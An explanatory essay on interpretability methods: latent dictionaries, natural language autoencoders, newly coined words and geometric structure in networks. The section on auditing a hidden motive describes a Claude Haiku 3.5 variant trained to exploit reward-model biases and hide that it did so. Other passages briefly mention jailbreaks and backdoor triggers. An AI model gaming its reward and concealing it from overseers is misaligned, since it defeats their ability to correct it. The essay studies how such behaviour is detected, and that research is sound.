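
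The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together on passages of web text, each cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. The model under study processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed its activations from the second, and the decoder used the result to predict the third. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its users, such as what jobs they have.

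This puts the system between the two camps, because its answers are ordinary sentences but everything in them must come from the latents, the question or the decoder's general knowledge. In one example, a user asks about hormonal imbalances and the decoder must report whether the model assumes that the user is a man. Two of the relevant latents have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Neither label contains the word "male", but the decoder can connect the names with men, as might a person reading the list. The decoder also receives a separate list of latents for each token, in order, which preserves some of the structure that a single list loses.

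A researcher can check the decoder's answers against the latents that were active. When the model refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active latents had a label that mentions legal contexts, but that label also covers full stops, so the latent might be active on many harmless prompts too. A second example is more convincing. When asked about the model's error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of cases, and latents for dates were among the most active in over 90 percent. Other researchers had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error.

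The system also allows a rare direct test of how much information a list loses. On questions about users, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA model that received complete activations, provided the training data included at least 36 million tokens. Results were mixed on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would normally refuse. For one jailbreak that disguises the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50 percent of the time, while every other method was below 30 percent. For a more complicated one, replacing the list with the full activations more than tripled the decoder's success rate, although it had never trained on activations in that form. This means the list was missing important information. But performance with the list was still improving as the training data grew, and the problem may be this dictionary rather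 than lists in general.

### How to train a natural language autoencoder

All of these systems learn from answers or texts that researchers already have. An NLA instead uses the activation itself to judge the description. It has two language models. The verbalizer writes a text, called an explanation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. An explanation counts as better when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

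Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It then writes an explanation, usually several short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its activation at the last token into the copy. If h is the original activation and z is the explanation, the loss is

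L = the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and 0.15 from their copies, the FVE is 0.7.

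Training straight from the copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This training typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

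They then trained both models on the loss, without any more summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of separate words and gradients can't pass back through them to adjust its weights. For the NLAs of open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from each one, and training makes explanations with smaller errors more likely. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

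For the tennis headline, suppose one explanation says Djokovic beat Nadal and another says Nadal beat Djokovic. If the activation represents the winner and the reconstructor has learned to use word order, the true explanation will produce a better copy of the activation, and training will reinforce that explanation. No one has to create a latent for that result or choose the relation "beat" in advance. But if the activation doesn't represent the winner, the two explanations may score about equally well, in which case training won't favor the true one.

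A high FVE is not evidence that text is more accurate than a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had FVEs in the same range, although the models and the activations differ. The explanations can also be long. One of almost 500 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to about 8,300 bits, while the lists of latents that Ayonrinde and colleagues considered for GPT-2 took about 1,400 bits. Ordinary English uses only a fraction of its capacity, but the advantage of text still has to lie in what it expresses rather than in accuracy or brevity.

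Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they could predict what an activation should contain, and the explanations became more informative as the FVE rose. Some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent. Chalnev had independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev concluded that the round trip worked but didn't show that the descriptions were good.

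### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be in English, or even to make sense. The verbalizer could write strings of meaningless tokens that the reconstructor has learned to decode. It could also copy out the input text, from which the reconstructor could compute the activation.

The supervised start makes a private code less likely because the verbalizer already writes coherent summaries when reinforcement learning begins. In early runs without it, some explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. A second safeguard is a penalty that grows as the probabilities the verbalizer gives to words drift from those it gave at the start of reinforcement learning. Dubach (2026) describes this penalty in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* and argues that it does the most to prevent a private code. The verbalizer cannot copy out the whole input because explanations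 are shorter than the training texts, though some do quote whole sentences.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the information had been in odd word choices or the order of the points, the reconstructor should have failed. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. The quality of the writing did decline steadily, however, and the researchers expect that enough further training would produce a code.

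A drawback of the safeguards is that the explanations keep the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings. Dubach objects that the result is partly Opus 4.5's idea of what a model's thoughts should sound like, and the request for the summaries did tell Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". Readers should therefore not treat an explanation's tone, or its division into four or five points, as a discovery about the activation. The objection applies less to the content, because reinforcement learning roughly doubled the FVE without using any summaries.

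### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If an explanation describes something the model uses, we should be able to change what the model does by editing the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "a starving rabbit". Earlier research on Claude Haiku 3.5 found that the model represents the rhyme before starting the second line. The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit several times, although the word had not yet appeared.

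The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second, which left a vector Δ for the change. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded in only about half of the samples, and some of the others were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructor's version of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier research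 had located the plan.

The experiment connects the explanation to the model's behaviour, but the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a hidden instruction contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of an activation from the formula and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. The result is fragile because small changes to the prompt affect which numbers the model gives, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

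Neither experiment shows that text can do something labels can't. Researchers changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" by swapping latents, and someone with latents for "rabbit" and "mouse" could try the same with the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that explanations affect outputs in roughly the way latents sometimes do.

### Finding what nobody asked about

An NLA doesn't need to be asked a specific question, which is useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian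 speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Explanations can also suggest what to look for in a circuit. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and the early answer influenced the model's response more than the tool's answer did. The explanations were quicker to read than the graph, but the evidence about causes came from the graph.

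### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The most direct comparison between text and latents comes from an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that described 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate and score responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

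In its account of how researchers built the model, Anthropic explains that nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. An auditor can therefore find the chocolate habit and many others without finding the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as successful only if it established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

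The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent that could run many tests before submitting a report. Its tools varied between runs, in combinations that drew on talking to the model, applying an NLA to the model's activations, inspecting the model's SAE latents and searching the model's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE at the same layer, just before the middle of the network, using only generic data that did not include the invented documents. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

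Auditors who had an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA to the response. Some of the NLA's explanations described the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases", and a few named the Oxford study. The SAE gave the auditor latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

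Critics of dictionaries predict this kind of failure. Given latents for chocolate, doctors and dozens of other topics, a reader would still have to guess why they belong together. A short English phrase explains the connection, which no combination of the labels using AND or OR can do.

### What the audit can settle

However, a dictionary could have included the missing idea. In an earlier audit of the same model, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents. Other researchers had already found a latent for reward-model biases near the middle of the network, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that layer. When Anthropic reproduced the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an SAE latent related to reinforcement learning, taken from the original Llama, was active in the altered model. The audit therefore shows that one dictionary trained on generic data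 lacked a useful entry, but not that the idea can only be expressed in sentences.

Both tools were trained on generic data, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the invented documents. The verbalizer could therefore have recognised chocolate in the activation and supplied the rest using what it had learned from those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing the success to NLA training drawing out knowledge that the altered model already had. This is fine for an auditor, who only wants to discover the motive, but it weakens the case that the activation contained the idea and the SAE missed it. A verbalizer built from the unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations, since it would not have been trained on documents about the supposed Oxford study.

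The result also depends on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, much like the SAE. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier research to show which layer to use.

When the auditor could search all of the training data, NLAs raised its success rate, while SAEs again did not help. When it could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, a plain search usually found them almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that auditors discovered, but they helped auditors connect a habit to its motive. These results all come from one model, with a motive that researchers had planted.

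### Beyond a single activation

An NLA explanation describes one activation at one layer. It doesn't show how the model computed that activation, how representations from different layers combine, or how activations for related inputs are arranged in space. It also can't show which part of the activation produced a given phrase, whereas the sparse list in Huang and colleagues' system at least narrows this down. These are reasons to use text alongside latents and circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) even gave single SAE latents to a verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels.

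The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A researcher has to choose which tokens to explain, whereas an SAE needs little enough compute to run on all of them.

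*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) warns that text explanations from both oracles and NLAs can be inaccurate or incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes instead of trusting individual details.

Even a perfectly truthful verbalizer might be unable to put everything into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. The model may respond to the trigger without being able to describe it, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. The researchers don't know how common such cases are.

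## The case for new words and for geometry

A natural language autoencoder can write any English sentence, but it cannot express anything that can't be said in English. Some researchers think that networks represent such things and want to coin words for them. Others think that labels miss the shapes that activations form in space, and that describing these shapes takes mathematics. A researcher can accept either claim without the other. For example, a network could store an unnamed concept as a single direction, or it could arrange familiar concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle.

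### Why English might not be enough

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words. They assume without proof that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their main example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general concept nobody has yet identified lay behind it. They also expect concepts that people and machines seem to share, such as positive sentiment, to differ in their details.

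Their next premise is that interpretability is a communication problem. Researchers need a way to refer to a machine's concept before they can study how it differs from a human one. People who share an activity solve this problem by coining words. Chess players say "fork" and "pin" because explaining these patterns every time would take too long.

They also argue that a word needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything but conveys very little. Descriptions of networks can fail in the same two ways. A complete record of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody treats having one as understanding the network. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is easy to understand but too vague to show what the chess program will do next. A good new word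 would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It would also name something people can learn with help, even if they could not have found it alone.

If these premises are right, coining words is a sensible way to describe what machines represent. People can use a new word in ordinary sentences and build compounds from it, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word may also reduce confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded readers that the neuron might not track exactly what people mean by sentiment.

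Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long enough English description might explain any concept, but object that such descriptions would be cumbersome and hard to combine. This is a large concession, because if every machine concept has a description in English, a new word only abbreviates it, as "sidewalktree" abbreviated a tree beside a sidewalk. The case for new words then rests on brevity, and Ayonrinde and colleagues' accounting supports it, since a combination that comes up often enough deserves its own entry. But to show that ordinary vocabulary is too small, and not just cumbersome, researchers would need to find a concept that no English description conveys.

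### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to teach a language model a new word. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers, before its first layer. The researchers add a word w to the vocabulary with a new embedding E_w, which starts out random or as a copy of another word's embedding. They then collect prompts x that contain the new word, each with a chosen response y_c that shows the intended meaning and a rejected response y_r that does not. Training looks for

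the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so its behaviour on prompts without the new word doesn't change at all. The word gets its meaning entirely from the responses that follow it.

In one experiment, prompts asked the model Gemma to "ensure" that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. Gemma never met the requirement on the test questions, but it succeeded much more often when the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word.

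Another word stood for diversity. For the training data, a stronger model wrote several answers to each question while reading its earlier ones, so that each answer differed from the last. The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 attempts 69 percent of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 percent even with 100 attempts. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose sharply.

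These experiments show that a single new embedding can usefully change a model's behaviour, but length and diversity are human concepts that already have names. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to learn a concept from the model. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an "extremely" good response, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. Adding "not" reduced the average to 3.2, although the word had never appeared with "not" in training. This is modest evidence that the word combines with ordinary English. It reveals less about which qualities Gemma scores highly, because the researchers still had to work those out by reading the responses. They noticed effusive, rich language at one extreme and refusals at the other.

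### Asking the model what the word means

A model can also describe its new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma. They asked the model twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model turned the replies into a single description.

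They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. A score of 0 percent means the model behaves as it normally would, and 100 percent means it matches the examples used to train the word. The new words scored 92 percent on average and the descriptions 83 percent. The model also suggested single-word synonyms, but even the best synonym for each new word scored only 39 percent on average.

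For these concepts, a paragraph of English did nearly as much as the new word. One exception was a word that made the model use "like" very often, which scored 103 percent while the model's description of it scored only 32 percent. The model failed to describe its own word even though English can easily express "use the word 'like' a lot".

A high score shows only that a description produces more of the measured behaviour. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, and its instructions included replying with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but they are not what most people would expect if they asked for an incorrect answer.

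Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers, and its suggestions included "lack". When they then asked the model for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, since few people would take it to mean "brief". This supports the premise that people and models can attach different meanings to the same word. It doesn't show that models have concepts that people don't, because brevity is a familiar concept.

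A better candidate for an unfamiliar concept came from an experiment in which one new word stood for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. This English definition is short, accurate and easy to understand, but it would give a reader little idea which responses qualified. Gemma's responses had the property 28 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt, and 67 percent of the time with the trained word.

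### Chess concepts without names

The best evidence for concepts that people lack comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers can read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although its training included no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that chess players don't have.

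They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that a direction v represented it. If the preferred line increases the concept, v should solve this problem:

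minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

Here z⁺_t is the network's activation t moves into the preferred line, z⁻_t is the activation at the same point in a worse line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in v. Minimising this sum encourages a vector with few nonzero entries. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. (A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum, so a working version must rule it out, for instance by requiring a gap between the two sides.)

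This produced many vectors, some of them for familiar ideas or for patterns that occurred in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.

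They then checked for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found a set of perpendicular directions for each collection. The novelty score of v is

(error when rebuilding v from k human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. The filter is sensible, but it compares games, not players' knowledge. A strong player might understand an idea that rarely appears in human games because opponents prevent it or it is too risky to try with limited time.

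Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final stage. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives ratings of 2700 to 2800 for three of them and 2600 to 2700 for the other. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

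| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula cannot give less than about 0.3 for these counts. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is considerably weaker than it would be if the standard error were 0.12.

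The study also had no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for odd, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who already routinely look for such moves. The student networks did have this comparison, so they provide stronger evidence than the grandmasters that the concepts are distinct. Schut and colleagues describe the human experiment as a proof of concept.

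### Are concepts taught by example describable?

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked an enemy pawn advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the enemy king's protection so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

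The grandmaster could explain both plans in ordinary chess language once AlphaZero's moves were available, but what the plans have in common is hard to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical patterns and the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully. The description would also fit a great many other positions. They compared the concept's vector with those of named concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links narrow down what the concept is but don't define it.

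Learning from examples does not prove that a concept has a description. People learn to recognise faces and tastes that they can't describe well enough for a stranger to recognise them. Someone who had never tasted umami could learn it from a few spoonfuls of broth, but would learn much less from a paragraph about the broth. Once several people have tasted it, they can name it and use the name with one another. People who had studied the chess puzzles could name the concepts in the same way. The names would mean little to anyone else, which is how advocates of neologisms expect new words to work.

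However, the grandmasters may have learned something that they could express in existing words, given enough time. A version of plug-in evaluation for people could help settle this. A grandmaster who had learned a concept would describe it in writing without using any of the puzzles, and a second grandmaster would read the description and attempt the new puzzles. If the second grandmaster improved as much as those who had studied examples, existing words would be enough. If repeated descriptions failed while the examples kept working, the concept would be a good candidate for a new word. Schut and colleagues deliberately taught without written explanations, so their results are compatible with either outcome.

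Some concepts may resist both methods. In the 2023 version, one concept involved giving up material for space. Before any teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles for this concept. After the teaching, the same grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle because the opponent could keep the extra material. The player might have learned the concept with more examples. The study provides little evidence about concepts that humans cannot learn, because the researchers selected the ones that were easiest to teach.

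### Seven days and one rotation

Labels have trouble capturing geometry even when every word is familiar. Suppose a network places the days of the week in order, evenly around a circle. Neighbouring days are then 2π/7 radians, or about 51 degrees, apart.

| Day | Angle | Position (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | 51° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 103° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
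| Thursday | 154° | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | 206° | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | 257° | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | 309° | (0.62, −0.78) |

A dictionary could have one latent for each day, with seven perfectly accurate labels. They name the seven points, but nothing in the list shows that Wednesday comes two days after Monday. On the circle, "two days later" is a rotation by 4π/7, or about 103 degrees:

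(x, y) → (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y)

This takes Monday's position to Wednesday's. It also takes Saturday's position at (−0.22, −0.97) to Monday's at (1, 0), apart from rounding, so the rule needs no exception for the end of the week.

Someone who prefers labels could represent a two-day shift with seven arrows, from "Monday" to "Wednesday", from "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and so on. Covering every shift from zero to six days would take 49 arrows. On the circle, a shift of n days is a rotation by 2πn/7, so one formula replaces all 49 arrows. The formula also leads to predictions that the arrows do not. If the network computes with the circle, rotating an activation by 2π/7 within the plane of the circle should move its answer on by one day, whatever the shift in the question. Small errors in position should make the network confuse Monday with Tuesday or Sunday more often than with Thursday.

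If a feature has to be a direction with a meaning of its own, neither x nor y qualifies. Both numbers are needed to identify the day, because x is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The values of x also don't correspond to any property of days that a person would think to name.

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models contain such circles. They found them for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models answered questions such as which day falls two days after Monday. The results indicated that the models use the circles to compute the answers. Evidence of use matters more than the shape itself, because activations can contain patterns that later layers don't use.

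The circle describes how the network stores the days of the week and moves between them, which the seven labels can't do. It doesn't reveal a concept that people lack, since people already understand "two days later".

### Why a network might bend a line

A quantity such as temperature has two ends and doesn't repeat, so a network could store it along a straight line, but this would limit what a linear probe could read. Let t be the temperature in a text about the weather, from −1 for freezing to 1 for scorching. If the network stores t along a single direction, every linear probe returns ct + b for some constants c and b. As t increases, this value can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level, so no linear probe can return a high value for "mild" and low values at both ends.

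The network can solve this problem by storing the temperature as a point on a curve, (t, t²). The first number still runs from cold to hot, and a probe that computes 1 − t² gives 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. Another probe could read t² and raise the probability of the word "extreme" for both freezing and scorching weather. The extra dimension lets later layers read all of these properties in a single linear step, which is the reason Elhage and colleagues gave for expecting features to be directions.

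Gurnee and colleagues described a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. The activations for different counts lie along a curve in a space of only a few dimensions, and individual latents respond to different stretches of it. Attention heads twist the curve in a way that lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line. Labels such as "about 40 characters into the line" could be accurate for every latent and still leave out this estimate, which the model uses to predict when a new line starts.

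### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that everything a network represents is a direction. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If this is true, a large enough dictionary with good labels is a complete description of the network. Few researchers defend the hypothesis in this form, but any plan to make a network safe by listing all its features and checking each one depends on something close to it.

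The circle of days is evidence against the claim about directions, and AlphaZero's unnamed concepts, if they are real, are evidence against the claim about meanings. Critics of the hypothesis also have more general objections.

The world doesn't obviously divide into simple concepts. "Dog" could be a basic concept or a collection of breeds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A large enough dictionary might learn nine latents, such as "red square" and "blue circle", instead of the six features that the network uses. Each label would be correct, but the catalogue wouldn't show that colours and shapes combine freely.

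Another objection is that a network may need internal variables that correspond to nothing in the text. A computer program, for example, often uses a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. Someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs when the counter was 3 might find nothing in common among them. Researchers usually label a latent by comparing the texts that activate it, so they could easily dismiss a latent for such a variable as uninterpretable. They would have to look at its role in the computation to understand what it means.

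The deepest objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents a rule explicitly if some part of it stands for the rule, as a line in a rulebook does. It represents the rule tacitly if its behaviour follows the rule without any part standing for it. Dennett argued that some representation has to be tacit, because a system that looked up a rule for every step would need another rule for applying the first, and so on without end. AlphaZero, for example, may choose one move over another because its search through many continuations gave the first a better average result. The choice then depends on the whole search, and the network need not contain a direction that represents the reason for it.

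If so, coining a word for a direction or finding the right shape helps only when the network contains something for it to describe. Explaining a tacit rule requires describing the process, which is closer to what researchers look for in circuits. The same problem limits what a vector from AlphaZero's network can explain about moves that depend on the search, although Schut and colleagues partly address this by using the search to choose the lines they compare.

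The argument shows that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not how much of a real network is tacit. There is good evidence that many features are directions, and dictionaries can be useful to researchers even if only some are. The strong hypothesis is also hard to refute, because "feature" is vague enough for a defender to call the whole circle of days one feature. And a direction that seems meaningless may be a counterexample, or it may have a meaning that nobody has yet put into words.

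### How latents cover a curve

The best reply to the argument from geometry is that dictionaries can capture curves, but need more than one latent for each. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can represent a manifold, meaning a shape such as a curve or surface.

The latents can tile the shape, with each responding to a small region. For the circle of days, seven latents would each point at one day. The cosine of the angle between neighbouring days is 0.62, so with any threshold above 0.62, each latent is active only on its own day, which makes it easy to label.

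Alternatively, a small group of latents can act as coordinates for the space that contains the shape. Because latents can't have negative strengths, a simple choice for the circle is four latents that point right, up, left and down. Wednesday becomes 0.97 × "up" plus 0.22 × "left". These four latents rebuild every day perfectly, but their labels would be confusing. "Right" is active on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and "up" from Tuesday to Thursday, so a person who labelled them from excerpts might conclude that the network had divided the week into strange overlapping periods.

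The sparsity penalty favors tiles when the dictionary has enough latents for them. With seven latents, the strengths for Wednesday can sum to 1, while with four they sum to 1.19. But a continuous curve, such as the temperature scale, doesn't divide naturally into a set number of tiles, so the size of the dictionary partly determines how many there are.

Goodfire, a company that studies interpretability, trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and other shapes to see what SAEs do in practice. As the researchers changed the number of latents used to rebuild each point, the SAEs moved between tiling, which Goodfire calls "shattering", and the coordinate solution, which it calls "compact capture". In between, each latent covered a broader region and shared it with several others. SAEs trained on real language models were in this intermediate state, known as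 dilution. Bhalla and colleagues consider it a suboptimal way to recover continuous structure, because it lacks the clear regions of tiling and uses more latents than shared coordinates would.

### Putting the pieces back together

Dilution suggests a way to recover the shapes. Goodfire records which latents are active on a large number of activations and groups the ones whose patterns of activity depend on each other. It then looks at how the activations are arranged in the space that each group spans. Nobody has to specify a shape or a topic in advance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found several clear curves and surfaces. Goodfire's post shows selected examples, so it is hard to tell how often a group of latents forms a recognisable shape.

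Overlap between latents probably makes the underlying shape easier to find. If each day's latent were active on one token in a thousand, and never at the same time as another day's, a researcher would need a great deal of text to distinguish the days' latents from unrelated ones, because two unrelated latents that rare would coincide only about once in a million tokens. The connection is much more obvious when neighbouring latents are often active together. A dictionary with cleaner labels could therefore make the shape harder to find.

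This supports the defenders of dictionaries, because the regrouped description uses the same latents, and their directions and strengths already contained the shape that the labels left out. Critics are right that labels are not enough in these cases, but that doesn't mean the dictionary was the wrong tool. How accurately a group of straight directions can follow a curve is a separate question, and some of the curve may end up in the reconstruction error.

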